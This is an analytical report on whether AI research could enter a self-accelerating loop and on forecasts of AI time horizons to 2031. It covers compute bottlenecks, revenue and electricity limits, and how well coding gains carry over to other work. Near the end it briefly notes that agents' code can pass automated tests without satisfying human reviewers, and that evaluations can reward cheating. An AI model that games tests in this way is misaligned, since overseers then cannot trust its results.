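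Davidson thinks the bias is small because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and training runs don't grow much in that time. To check, a company could train a model with its new algorithms and the previous year's computing power, then see how much computing power its old algorithms would need to match the result. In Davidson's illustration, the usual method gives a gain of 3.3 times and the corrected one gives 2.5 times.

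The numbers are invented, but even a correction of that size would matter. It would lower the growth of efficiency by about a quarter on a logarithmic scale, enough to bring an r of 1.2 down to 0.9. A correction can therefore move the estimate from above 1 to below it, even if it is small compared with the other uncertainties. Davidson asks AI companies to publish the data, which would establish the size of the bias without revealing how any of the algorithms work.

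### Whether labour can replace experiments

Direct evidence on substitution between labour and computing power is even thinner. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first empirical estimate for leading AI companies, and two versions of their model gave opposite results. When they counted all research computing power as the input, the elasticity of substitution, σ, was 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which would mean labour could replace computing power fairly easily. When they allowed for the growing size of experiments near the frontier, σ was −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative elasticity makes no sense here, so the natural reading is zero, which means extra labour achieves nothing without more computing power.

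The two versions rest on different assumptions about how large researchers' experiments must be. If researchers can learn most of what they want to know from small experiments, a fixed stock of chips supports a great deal of research. If they have to test ideas at nearly the size of the best current model, each test needs more computing power every year, and the same chips allow fewer tests. Whitfill and Wu caution that data on wages and research computing power are limited, and they plan randomised trials to measure σ more directly. Until someone runs such trials, the standard errors understate the uncertainty, because the gap between the two versions is much larger.

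These estimates allow a rough calculation. Ho and Whitfill estimate that spending on computing power grows 3.7-fold a year. If staff grows 2.4-fold a year, Greenblatt's weights imply that research effort grows about 2.9-fold a year. If efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year, r is about 0.87. Multiplying r by the labour weight of 0.55 gives 0.48, far below the 1 needed for runaway growth. By Davidson's formula, the loop would then make software progress about 1.9 times as fast, but wouldn't make it accelerate further.

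Reaching 1 would require efficiency to improve about sevenfold a year. Davidson mentions rumours of tenfold yearly gains at AI companies, which would be enough. But a correction for scale the size of the one in his example would cut ten to just under six, which is again too little to reach 1. Public estimates therefore suggest that the speedup would level off, but unpublished figures from a single company could reverse that conclusion.

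### Efficiency and capability

The models discussed so far describe AI software with a single number, so in them enough copies of a weak AI can replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds that implausible for research, because the same logic implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research a unit of computing power produces on those tasks.

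Neither efficiency gains nor capability gains can sustain acceleration alone. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster, but the remaining tasks are still limited by how fast people work. With Tadepalli's baseline elasticity between tasks, 0.61, unlimited AI labour on half of all tasks would raise research output at most about 6-fold, and on 90% of tasks at most about 370-fold. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of work, but a fixed number of chips has to cover all of them. If the available AI labour equals nine times the human staff, for example, total research can't exceed ten times what the staff would do alone.

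An explosion requires both of these returns to be above 1:

efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research effort

capability returns = k × s × growth of time horizons / [(1 − σ) × growth of research effort]

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, not between labour and experiments. The growth rates are logarithmic, and the first ratio is the 1.07 discussed above. The second ratio relies on METR's time horizons. Tadepalli assumes that an AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer. k describes how quickly the amount of remaining work falls as tasks get longer. At the baseline of 1.31, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that only people could do before. s, set at 0.46, is the share of horizon growth that came from better software. It is included because growth in training compute would not be part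 of the loop.

Baseline capability returns are 3.45, well above 1. Tadepalli then drew the inputs 200,000 times from ranges that span the published evidence. Efficiency returns exceeded 1 in 56% of draws, capability returns in 85%, and both in 49%. In 37% of draws, slow efficiency progress alone prevented the explosion. Tadepalli warns against treating the 49% as a probability, since it depends on the chosen ranges. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of draws. Learning how fast efficiency improves would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while learning the other five inputs together would remove 24%.

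The capability estimate of 3.45 is uncertain. Tadepalli derived k from only 15 tasks longer than four hours, because METR had measured human times for so few long tasks. Including all tasks over one hour lowers k to 0.52 and the estimate to about 1.4. Setting σ to zero, so that no task can make up for another, has a similar effect. Making both changes lowers the estimate to about 0.5. METR's newer, shorter doubling time for horizons would raise the capability estimate somewhat, but not the efficiency estimate.

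Tadepalli's efficiency estimate may also be too low because it misses gains in quality above a fixed score. The model counts doing a task better as efficiency, just like doing it more cheaply, but the data measure only the cost of reaching that score. An AI that chose research directions better than the best people would be a large gain in quality, and Tadepalli acknowledges leaving out an explosion driven by such ability. The model also leaves out computing power for experiments, and including it would make an explosion harder. It isn't suited to fully automated research either, because it assumes people always keep some share of the tasks.

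### How quickly an explosion could unfold

Forethought's model begins with AI that has already automated AI research, which is where Tadepalli's model stops. It holds computing power for experiments constant and lets research labour rise in proportion to the software level. The timing depends most on assumptions about how much progress speeds up when automation arrives and whether returns to research are high enough for it to keep accelerating afterwards.

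Davidson also has a simpler toy model, which the AI Futures Project used in November. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that this model leads to superintelligence in around a year if a "software-only singularity" occurs, meaning runaway progress without additional hardware. The illustrative numbers from earlier show how the time can be so short. If automation cuts the first doubling to two months and each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last, ten doublings take just under a year and make the software a thousand times as good. If each takes 1.27 times as long instead, ten doublings take six years.

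Nearly everything therefore depends on whether the condition in that result holds. The toy model assumes that AI meets the condition for an explosion and calculates how fast the explosion would be, so it can't be evidence that AI will meet the condition.

Davidson went through METR's findings at Anthropic one link at a time for evidence on the condition. The clearest change is in how much research labour a better model supplies. Anthropic's models improved by about two years' worth of progress at the old rate, and the labour they supplied seems to have risen much more than Davidson would have expected from that improvement.

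Davidson learned less about whether labour can substitute for computing power. The pace of progress roughly doubled even though training compute did not grow any faster, which counts against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps. This result doesn't test the more moderate view, which Davidson finds more plausible, that computing power limits the speedup to several times today's pace. METR's finding concerns only training compute, so faster growth in computing power for experiments could still explain part of the acceleration.

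The last link is how much progress a given research effort produces. METR thinks factors other than AI contributed to the speedup in late 2025, and Davidson takes this as a sign that progress had become easier. A sceptic who credits AI with little of the speedup should therefore raise their estimate of the returns to research, unless hiring or experiments also sped up. But if the cause was a new training method, the measured returns would rise for a year or two even though later ideas were no easier to find.

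### The case for bottlenecks

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists several inputs that could limit the feedback loop: human labour, data, and computing power for experiments, training and running the AI researchers. The three uses of computing power compete. If a company with a fixed number of chips moves half of its experimental computing power to running agents, Greenblatt's exponents imply that research effort falls by 27% if research labour stays the same. The agents would have to multiply research labour by about 1.8 to offset that loss.

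Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, answer the argument about experiments with a thought experiment about a company that has the same computing power as a leading AI laboratory but far fewer researchers and much less time. Most people would expect this company to find far fewer good algorithms. They argue that if having less labour slows progress that much, a company with a huge number of very fast AI researchers should do much better than today's laboratories.

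The thought experiment shows that labour matters at today's level, but it is weaker evidence about what happens far above that level. With σ at 1 and Greenblatt's weights, a tenth of the labour leaves 28% of the research effort, and ten times the labour raises effort 3.5-fold. With σ at 0.5, a tenth of the labour leaves 17%, but ten times the labour only doubles the effort. The slow company does badly in both cases, so readers can hardly use their intuition about it to tell the cases apart, even though the fast company's results differ greatly.

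Judgment may limit research progress more than the amount of labour does. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a shortage of people can hold back progress if agents help with only some parts of research. According to Kwa, Anthropic said in April that its speedup was concentrated in engineering work, not research judgment. If people still have to choose what to try, faster coding mostly gives them a longer queue of experiments to rank.

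Those who expect the speedup to compound reply that AI's judgment is improving too, and that better judgment can ease the shortage of experiments. If one in ten of a company's experiments leads to a useful improvement and better choices raise that to one in five, the same chips yield twice as many improvements. Lifland and colleagues extrapolate AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing which ideas to pursue, and expect it to catch up within about a year even if progress doesn't accelerate further. Their forecast assumes a steady trend in a skill that is much harder to measure than coding.

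A lack of data could limit the loop when automatic tests can't supply the feedback that reinforcement learning needs. It may take months to see whether a research choice was good, so each choice provides little to learn from. AI companies can partly get around this with small, quick experiments, but only if the results also hold in large training runs.

Training also takes time, however quickly researchers think. Suppose a new generation of AI takes six months, three for research and three for the training run. Making the research ten times as fast cuts the total to 3.3 months, so generations arrive only 1.8 times as fast. A company can shorten the run by accepting a smaller gain per generation, or by improving an existing model instead of retraining it. More efficient algorithms also reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. Training time therefore slows the loop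 but probably doesn't set a fixed limit on it.

Davidson reports that METR saw no evidence that significant bottlenecks would appear within the next 12 months, though METR wasn't confident and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks. Even if METR is right, that would reveal little about the following years. If computing power caps the speedup at, say, five times the current pace, progress could accelerate until it reached that cap, and the data from that period would look much like the start of an explosion.

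## Extending a short trend to five years

Growth models of AI research depend on several quantities that nobody has measured well. A forecaster can avoid estimating these by extending the trend line on METR's chart of time horizons to 2031, which requires only the current horizon and its doubling time. But a small change in the doubling time makes a very large difference after five years, and METR's data have supported several doubling times since 2025.

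### Five years from 27 hours

By November 2026, the best public models had a 50% time horizon of up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks, according to Kinniment and colleagues. If the horizon doubles every d months, then after t months it is:

horizon = 27 hours × 2^(t/d)

The table applies this formula to five years and counts 2,000 hours as a work-year. All four doubling times come from METR.

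| Period behind the doubling time | Doubling time | Doublings in five years | Horizon in November 2031 | Work-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 7 months | 8.6 | 10,000 hours | 5 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 13.9 | 420,000 hours | 210 |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 16.7 | 2.8 million hours | 1,400 |
| Since 2024, measured in January 2026 | 89 days | 20.6 | About 40 million hours | About 20,000 |

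Choosing a doubling time of 3.6 months instead of 7 changes the result by a factor of three over one year and about 270 over five. People who forecast only a year ahead can therefore treat the choice as minor. In January 2026, Cotra calculated that the trend since 2019 implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, then raised the median forecast to 24 hours because the recent doubling time might be shorter. A forecast for 2031 would need a much larger adjustment to account for the same uncertainty.

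Even the trend from a single period gives a wide range of forecasts. For models released since 2023, METR (2026) gives an interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time. Five years of doubling would lead to a time horizon of about 1,850 work-years at the fast end of that interval and about 35 at the slow end.

Fitting the trend to a long period averages out lucky releases and odd tasks, while fitting it to a short one leaves out the years before companies trained reasoning models. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. A forecast based on the older data will be too low if the change is permanent, and one based on the newer data will be too high if progress in 2025 was just unusually fast.

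Errors in the current horizon matter much less than errors in the doubling time. If METR's horizons are off by a factor of 2.3, as ErnestScribbler thinks possible, the forecast for 2031 changes by the same factor, equal to about four months of growth at the November pace. But if the true doubling time is only 10% longer than 3.6 months, the forecast falls by a factor of 2.9.

Two forecasters can disagree by a factor of hundreds about the time horizon in 2031 but by less than two years about when an agent will be able to complete a year-long project. Starting from 27 hours, the horizon reaches one work-year in autumn 2028 if it doubles every 3.6 months, in early 2029 if it doubles every 131 days, and in mid-2030 if it doubles every 7 months.

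A sceptic can also reject the starting point. Naam prefers data from work inside AI companies. In that data, OpenAI's 80% horizon is about 16 minutes. If that horizon doubles every 7 months, it reaches about 100 hours in five years, or two and a half work-weeks. If it doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches about 14 work-years.

Naam has reason to distrust horizons inferred from other scores. In early 2026, Todd used Anthropic's capability index to infer that Claude Mythos Preview had horizons of about 40 hours at 50% success and 6 hours at 80% (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) reports that METR's own estimates for what appears to be an early version of the model were 17.4 and 3.1 hours. The inferred horizons were about twice as long, although 17.4 hours is beyond the range METR could measure reliably with its older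 tasks.

### What a task of 1,400 work-years would mean

Someone who works full time from age 25 to 65 puts in about 40 work-years, or 80,000 hours. Nobody can do a task of 1,400 work-years alone, so METR could never measure how long a person takes to finish it.

Teams do complete projects of that size, but their total working time depends on how they organise themselves. Suppose 200 engineers build a system in seven years, which is 1,400 work-years. A team of 20 might spend less time on coordination and finish in 30 years, which is 600 work-years. Both figures are correct human times for the same project. If the project splits easily into independent pieces, METR wouldn't count it as one long task.

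Measurement becomes impractical much earlier. METR usually collects about four human attempts per task, so timing 30 tasks of one work-year each would take 120 work-years of paid labour. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow tenfold in the year it takes to complete the first attempts.

Lewis (2026) argues more broadly, in *General capability*, that no measure of AI capability has steps that each mean the same amount of improvement, as every degree Celsius means the same rise in temperature. People need such a scale to say how much AI has improved. Human time is measured in hours, but Fithian found that equal multiples of it are not equal steps in difficulty for AI, even on tasks that people have attempted, and there are no data for tasks of 100 or 1,000 work-years.

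The very large figures are therefore best read as "longer than a career". With a doubling time of either 131 days or 3.6 months, the horizon passes the 80,000 hours of a career before the end of 2031. For practical purposes, the forecasts of 210 and 1,400 work-years then both mean that AI can complete, at least half the time, any well-specified software project that one person could complete in a lifetime of work. The difference between 5 and 210 work-years matters much more, because many real projects fall between them.

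### How quickly forecast errors grow

Past technologies give some idea of how far progress can stray from a forecast. In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), Farmer and Lafond model the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm changes by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock. The effect of each shock is permanent, so an unusually large fall in cost one year lowers the expected cost in every later year.

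Suppose a forecaster estimates the drift from the last m yearly changes and extends it τ years into the future. The error has two parts. Future shocks contribute a variance of K²τ, where K is the standard deviation of one year's shock. The estimate of the drift has a variance of K²/m, and extending it for τ years multiplies that variance by τ². Adding the two gives:

variance of the log error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

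For a five-year forecast, the variance of the error is 30K² with one year of data, about 11K² with four years and about 9K² with six, where K² is the variance of the random yearly changes around the drift. More data reduce only the error from estimating the drift, so a variance of 5K² would remain even if the drift were known perfectly.

The formula assumes that the yearly shocks are independent and normally distributed, that the drift and K stay constant, and that the forecaster knows K. A forecaster who estimates K from the same m changes must multiply the variance by (m − 1)/(m − 3), which raises the six-year figure to about 15K². This correction works only when m is greater than 3. One year of data gives only one change, which isn't enough to estimate K, so the forecaster must get K from another source.

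Greenblatt's doubling times give a rough value of K for time horizons. The doubling time was 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, so the natural logarithm of the horizon grew by 1.37 a year and then by 1.87. The standard deviation of those two rates is 0.36. Two rates are too few for a reliable estimate, and Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies were generally more volatile. Hard disks had a drift of 0.58 a year and a K of 0.32, while DNA sequencing had a drift of 0.84 and a K of 0.83. Time horizons have grown faster than either technology improved, so a K of 0.5 is a fairly modest guess.

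With that K and four years of data, the standard deviation of the log error is about 1.7. The 95% range around a central forecast of 210 work-years then runs from about 8 to about 5,700 work-years, a factor of 27 in each direction.

Even this range may be too narrow. Farmer and Lafond tested their method on 53 technologies by forecasting from the data available in each past year and comparing the forecasts with what happened. The errors grew with time roughly as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, probably because fast years tend to follow fast years. Doubling the variance widens the range for 2031 to between 2 and 22,000 work-years, which includes the 5 work-years from the 7-month trend.

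In the same tests, forecasts improved as the period of data, m, got longer, up to the 16 years that Farmer and Lafond report. But that result depends on a fairly stable drift, which is doubtful for AI given the change to reasoning models in 2024. In addition, most of the 53 technologies were chemicals, hardware and consumer goods whose costs fell by a few per cent a year. Time horizons aren't costs and grow several-fold a year, so the formula is more useful for showing how errors grow than for giving exact odds.

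Published forecasts based on fitted lines usually have much narrower ranges. Malo and colleagues estimate a doubling time of 129 days since 2023 and expect the horizon to reach a work-month of 167 hours between April 2027 and February 2028. They calculated this range by resampling the models used to fit the line 10,000 times. Their method treats a model's distance from the line as temporary noise, whereas in a random walk each model starts from where the last one ended up. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

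### Curves that agree now and diverge later

The forecasts so far assume exponential growth, but other curves also fit the same data. The table compares four curves that start at 27 hours with an initial doubling time of 3.6 months. The numbers are illustrative.

| Curve | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant doubling time | 270 hours | 2,700 hours | 2.8 million hours |
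| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 390 hours | 37,000 hours | No finite value |
| Each doubling takes 10% more time than the last | 220 hours | 1,100 hours | 34,000 hours |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 2,000 hours | 240 hours | 1,200 hours | 2,000 hours |

After one year, the highest and lowest curves differ by less than a factor of two, while METR's interval for a single model, Claude Opus 4.5, spanned a factor of more than four (170 to 729 minutes). A forecaster at the end of 2027 might therefore still be unable to tell which curve AI is following, even though the curves' values for 2031 range from one work-year to infinity.

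Each doubling in the faster-than-exponential curve takes 10% less time than the last (3.6 months, then 3.24, then 2.92), so the curve goes through infinitely many doublings and reaches infinity within 36 months. Some limit would have to stop the pattern before then.

One argument for such a curve starts from how agents fail. Suppose an agent makes ε serious errors per hour and a single error ruins the task. The chance of finishing a task of t hours is e^(−εt), and the 50% horizon is 0.69/ε. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Now suppose the agent also notices and repairs a share c of its errors:

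50% horizon = 0.69 / (ε × (1 − c))

Raising c from 90% to 95% doubles the horizon, and raising it from 95% to 99% then multiplies the horizon by five. Steady improvement in error correction could therefore make horizons grow faster and faster. Todd reports that many people expect something like this, reasoning that an AI with the planning skills for multiweek tasks should also manage multimonth ones.

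A reader of Todd's article objects that people don't work this way. A junior developer who can build a major feature over several weeks isn't necessarily as good as a senior developer at guiding a million-line project over several years. The objection is strong for tasks where early design choices have consequences months later. It is weaker for long but repetitive work, such as translating a large program into another language, where agents can check each piece as they go.

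At least one published curve of this kind was too steep. A reader pointed out in the comment thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) that the AI 2027 scenario's faster-than-exponential line showed an 80% horizon of 4 hours at the end of 2025. GPT-5, released that August, had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. This gap is evidence against that curve, but a gentler one could still be right.

An S-curve is just as hard to rule out. If L is the ceiling, H₀ the current horizon and g the initial growth rate, a common version is:

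H(t) = L / [1 + (L/H₀ − 1) × e^(−gt)]

An S-curve is almost the same as exponential growth while the horizon is far below the ceiling. When the exponential reaches a tenth of the ceiling, the S-curve is about 9% lower, and estimates of time horizons are too uncertain to show a difference that small. The S-curve is down to half the exponential's value only when the exponential reaches the ceiling.

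METR prefers an exponential because it has seen no sign of growth slowing. It also notes that when an S-curve is fitted only to early data, small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings. This is a good reason not to publish a ceiling, but it also makes the lack of a slowdown weak evidence that no ceiling exists. For example, at 27 hours, an S-curve with a ceiling of one work-year is still growing at about 99% of its initial rate.

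However, the exponential isn't an artefact of METR's method. Fithian points out that the statistical model never uses release dates, so it doesn't force the points onto a straight line. In January 2026, METR found that a straight line fitted its combined old and new estimates slightly less well than it had fitted the old ones. A gradual upward curve would worsen the fit, but so would a single trend break in 2024 or the change of tasks.

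### Predicting newer models from older ones

In October 2026, Malo and colleagues tested how well an earlier trend would have predicted later progress. They fitted a line to the horizons of leading models released in 2023 and 2024, then compared it with the horizons of the eight leading models that followed, up to April 2026. All eight had longer horizons than the line predicted. The median model's horizon was 3.6 times the prediction.

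A factor of 3.6 is 1.85 doublings, or about eight months of progress at the recent pace. That is a large error for a forecast less than a year and a half ahead. The trend underestimated progress, while sceptics usually warn of overestimates.

The eight misses are much weaker evidence than misses from eight separate forecasts would be, because one wrong trend line can cause all of them. If reasoning models raised both the level and the slope of the trend around the end of 2024, every later model would be above the old line. Malo and colleagues also used METR's revised 2026 estimates, which a forecaster at the end of 2024 didn't have. They warn that the choice of models and changes in the tasks may have affected the result.

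The line fitted to data since 2023 reaches 40 hours around December 2026, while the line fitted to data since 2019 reaches it in November 2027. In November 2026, METR reported 27 hours, which is a little below the first line but roughly nine months ahead of the second. The comparison is imperfect because METR had changed its tasks again, but so far it favours the line fitted since 2023.

A forecaster who expects the recent pace to last can therefore point out that the long-run trend has underpredicted progress for two years. A sceptic can reply that developers were adopting a new training method during those years, and that its gains may not repeat. The test can't settle the disagreement because it covers only the period when the new method was spreading.

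Requiring a higher success rate also delays the milestones. At 80%, the two lines reach a work-month between September 2028 and August 2030, and a work-year between January 2030 and August 2032. Even if the trend continues, an agent that completes year-long software tasks 80% of the time may not arrive within the five years.

### Computing power and money

AI companies have kept the trend going partly by increasing their inputs. The table shows what would happen if each input kept growing at its recent or assumed rate from 2026 to 2030.

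| Input | Growth per year | Growth from 2026 to 2030 | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | About 3.5 times | 150 times | Budgets, chips or electricity |
| Spending on computing power | 2.45 to 3.7 times | 36 to 190 times | Weak revenue or cautious investors |
| Revenue of leading AI companies | 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 | 105 to 490 times | The size of the economy |
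| Electricity | About 2.5 times | 39 times | Slow construction, grid limits or local opposition |
| Computing power for reinforcement learning | 10 times | 10,000 times | The size of the whole training budget |

Training compute has grown roughly three- to fourfold a year, and the table uses 3.5. Todd reports that the price of computing power has fallen by about 30% a year, so a company could buy 3.5 times as much each year by spending 2.45 times as much. Ho and Whitfill estimate that spending grows faster, by 3.7 times a year. At these rates, a company that spends $10 billion on computing power in 2026 would have to spend between $360 billion and $1.9 trillion in 2030. Few companies could pay the lower amount, and probably none could pay the higher one without a huge rise in revenue.

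Revenue has grown fast enough to make such spending conceivable for a while. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Growth like this can't last until 2030. If these companies earned $100 billion in 2026, they would earn $49 trillion in 2030 at the 2025 growth rate, more than the annual output of the United States, and about $10 trillion even at the 2024 rate.

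Part of the recent increase also comes from Anthropic's rising share of total revenue. OpenAI's revenue was growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's about 10-fold, so the combined growth rate would have risen even if neither company had grown faster than before. Todd is watching whether Anthropic can keep its pace now that it has caught up with OpenAI and can no longer grow mainly by taking customers from a larger rival.

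Companies pay for chips and buildings before they earn anything from them, so they depend on investors and lenders who believe revenue will keep rising. A disappointing year could lead to smaller budgets, slower improvement in the models and then even weaker revenue. This feedback also works in the other direction, as Todd notes, since better models are more useful to customers, whose spending pays for the next round of computing power.

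Slower growth in computing power wouldn't stop progress. Suppose the horizon doubles every 7 months and better software accounts for 46% of this growth, as in Tadepalli's model of AI research. If budgets stopped growing, companies could still buy about 1.4 times as much computing power each year because prices are falling. If software and computing power each kept their usual effect, the doubling time would lengthen from 7 months to about 11. Five years later, the horizon would be about 1,000 hours, or six work-months, instead of 10,000 hours.

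This calculation is probably too optimistic about software, because researchers need computing power to test new algorithms. The 46% share is also uncertain. It may be too low for the recent faster trend, since Anthropic's training compute didn't grow faster during the company's speedup.

### Chips, memory and electricity

More spending adds computing power only if there are enough chips to buy. According to Todd, the price of renting AI chips rose by 30% over four months in early 2026, after years of decline. If prices merely stop falling, a budget that grows 2.45-fold a year will buy 36 times as much computing power by 2030, instead of 150 times. That shortfall equals a little over a year of growth in computing power at the usual rate.

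Higher prices could also mean that AI has become more useful. Todd estimates that a common AI chip, Nvidia's H100, rents for about $2 an hour and can run about ten AI workers at GPT-5's level. If each of those workers could replace a person who earns $50 an hour, companies would pay far more than $2 an hour to rent the chip. Customers competing to use AI might then push up prices, which would make training more expensive but also make AI companies richer. Todd couldn't tell whether the increase was temporary or the start of a trend.

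Memory can limit the number of working AI systems even when processors are plentiful. AI chips need large amounts of fast memory, and manufacturers take years to build new factories. If memory production doubles each year while the supply of processors could triple, the number of working systems can only about double, unless designers use less memory in each one.

Electricity demand depends on how quickly chips become more efficient. If they do 1.4 times as much computing per watt each year, increasing training compute 3.5-fold a year requires 2.5 times as much power each year. A company that uses one gigawatt for training in 2026, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, would need 39 gigawatts in 2030. Spreading a training run across several sites makes grid connections easier to obtain but doesn't reduce the total power needed.

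A new data centre also needs land, a grid connection and usually local permission. Residents may object to higher electricity bills, water use or noise, and a town's refusal can delay a project for months or force it to move. One refusal has little effect on total data centre capacity, but widespread refusals would force companies to build where less power is available or costs are higher.

The tightest of these limits determines how much computing power can grow. If a company has enough electricity for 100 times its current computing power but enough chips for only 40 times, it can grow only 40-fold. Relieving one shortage may therefore help little until another eases too. This makes a gradual slowdown over several years more likely than a sudden stop, unless investors withdraw all at once.

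### Reinforcement learning as a one-time gain

Reinforcement learning would reach a limit even if money, chips and electricity stayed plentiful. Once its share of the training budget has risen from 3% to 30%, it can't rise tenfold again.

The effect on the trend can be large. Suppose, as an extreme case, that time horizons depend only on the computing power used for reinforcement learning, and that each tenfold increase lengthens them by the same factor. While that computing power grows tenfold a year, horizons double every 3.6 months. Once reinforcement learning's share of all training computing power stops rising, it can grow only as fast as the total, which grows 3.5-fold a year. Horizons would then double every 6.6 months, close to the pace METR measured for 2019 to 2025.

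The gain from a temporary speedup would remain after the speedup ended. After two years of doubling every 3.5 months instead of every 7, horizons would be about ten times as long as on the old trend, or two years ahead of it. Extending the temporary rate would be a mistake, however. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months for one more year and every 7 months after that, they would reach about 16 work-years by November 2031, compared with 1,400 if they kept doubling every 3.6 months.

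The evidence for this explanation is mixed. In August 2025, Greenblatt noted that companies had scaled up reinforcement learning a great deal and completed several training runs much larger than GPT-4's, yet there had been no very large jumps in progress that year. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that models might reach an 8-hour horizon by then, but GPT-5's was a little over 2 hours. Reinforcement learning may have contributed less per unit of computing power than its supporters expected. Or it may have helped gradually, which would appear as a steeper trend instead of a jump.

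METR's November figure shows no clear sign yet of the slowdown that some analysts expected once companies ran out of room to expand reinforcement learning. Companies may have had more room than outsiders thought, or other improvements may have replaced reinforcement learning's contribution. There is room for another year or two of unusually fast growth if reinforcement learning still takes less than 10% of training compute, but most of that room is gone if it takes nearly half.

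A jump in model size can create a similar temporary gain. Todd notes that Claude Mythos Preview cost customers about five times as much as earlier models, which suggests it was about five times as large. If its training compute also rose fivefold, Anthropic used up about 15 months of normal compute growth in one release.

The trend could continue even if each of these gains runs out, because companies might find another method that starts with a small share of the budget and then grows quickly, as reinforcement learning did. A forecast that extends the recent slope to 2031 assumes that companies will keep finding such methods, or that AI will speed up research enough to compensate if they don't. Two years of data from one new method can't show how likely this is, so forecasters would need to look at how often other technologies have kept improving this way.

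## Whether gains in coding carry over to other work

A forecast that correctly predicts the length of software tasks AI can finish in 2031 could still be badly wrong if applied to law, medicine, management, or the parts of AI research that aren't coding. METR's best-known time horizons come from software tasks that a program can score, and most paid work has no such program. Whether AI will make similar gains in other work depends partly on why it improved so fast at coding.

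### Why coding came first

Reinforcement learning, the training method behind much of the recent gain, needs a score for each attempt. Tests can often score code within seconds. Researchers call a task verifiable if a computer can check the result. Programmers have also published an enormous amount of practice material. A company can put back an old bug whose repair is public, let the model try to fix it, and run the tests that the original repair had to pass.

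Newsroom America notes that the method is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, such as when choosing a new research direction. The delay is probably the harder problem to solve. Suppose a company wants a million scores. At one cent per test run, scoring code costs $10,000. If an expert who earns $100 an hour needs ten minutes per score, the total is about $17 million for 83 work-years, which a leading AI company could pay. But if a research direction takes six months to succeed or fail, the company has to wait that long for the true score. If it uses expert opinion in the meantime, the model learns what experts approve of, including their mistakes.

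Epoch AI found a speedup on measures dominated by programming and mathematics, which it notes AI companies explicitly targeted. It warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. The gains are uneven even within software. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI agents fail most complex coding tasks on inference but succeed at 79% of checks on training runs.

### Time horizons in other fields

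METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the time-horizon method to benchmarks from other fields. In a January summary, METR (2026) reported that horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter. In visual computer use, an agent looks at a screen and operates ordinary programs by clicking and typing. Software horizons were about an hour and a half in mid-2025, so computer-use horizons were one or two minutes.

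METR found similar exponential trends across fields, so a gap between two fields amounts to a delay. Computer use trails software by a factor of 40 to 100, or 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, computer use would reach the mid-2025 level of software 21 to 27 months later, between spring and autumn 2027. At seven months per doubling, it would take three to four years.

This comparison is weak evidence about judgment, because the benchmarks in mathematics and computer use have answers that can be checked automatically. A contest problem has a correct number, and a script can check whether an agent changed the right setting. Computer use still lags far behind even though it is checkable, probably because models interpret images poorly. The parallel trends are evidence that progress spreads from one checkable subject to another, but they don't show that it spreads to work nobody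 can check automatically.

### When people score the code

In programming too, work that passes a test isn't always good. METR found that agents do substantially worse when people assess the whole result than when it is scored automatically. Tests check whether code behaves correctly in the cases someone thought to include. A reviewer also cares whether the next programmer can understand the code and whether it fits the rest of the project.

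Even a modest rejection rate can shorten a time horizon a lot. Suppose reviewers accept a share a of the solutions that pass the tests, whatever the length of the task. With METR's curve, the horizon at which half of all attempts satisfy the reviewers is:

reviewed horizon = h × (2a − 1)^(1/β)

Here h is the ordinary 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. With h at 12 hours and β at 0.56, as in the earlier example, an acceptance rate of 80% cuts the horizon to 4.8 hours, and 70% cuts it to 2.3 hours. At an acceptance rate of 50%, no task is short enough to reach the 50% success threshold. If the acceptance rate and β stay constant, so does the doubling time, and a forecaster who ignores reviewers would overestimate the horizon but still get its growth rate right. If models also learn to write code that reviewers like, the reviewed horizon grows faster than the tested one.

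### METR's tests of judgment

METR has begun to test abilities that no program can score. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues included judgment tasks relevant to automating AI research. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

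Designing evaluations is a good test of judgment because an evaluation's flaws often appear late. An evaluation can seem sensible at first but be too easy, reward cheating or measure the wrong ability, and its designer may learn this only after running several models on it.

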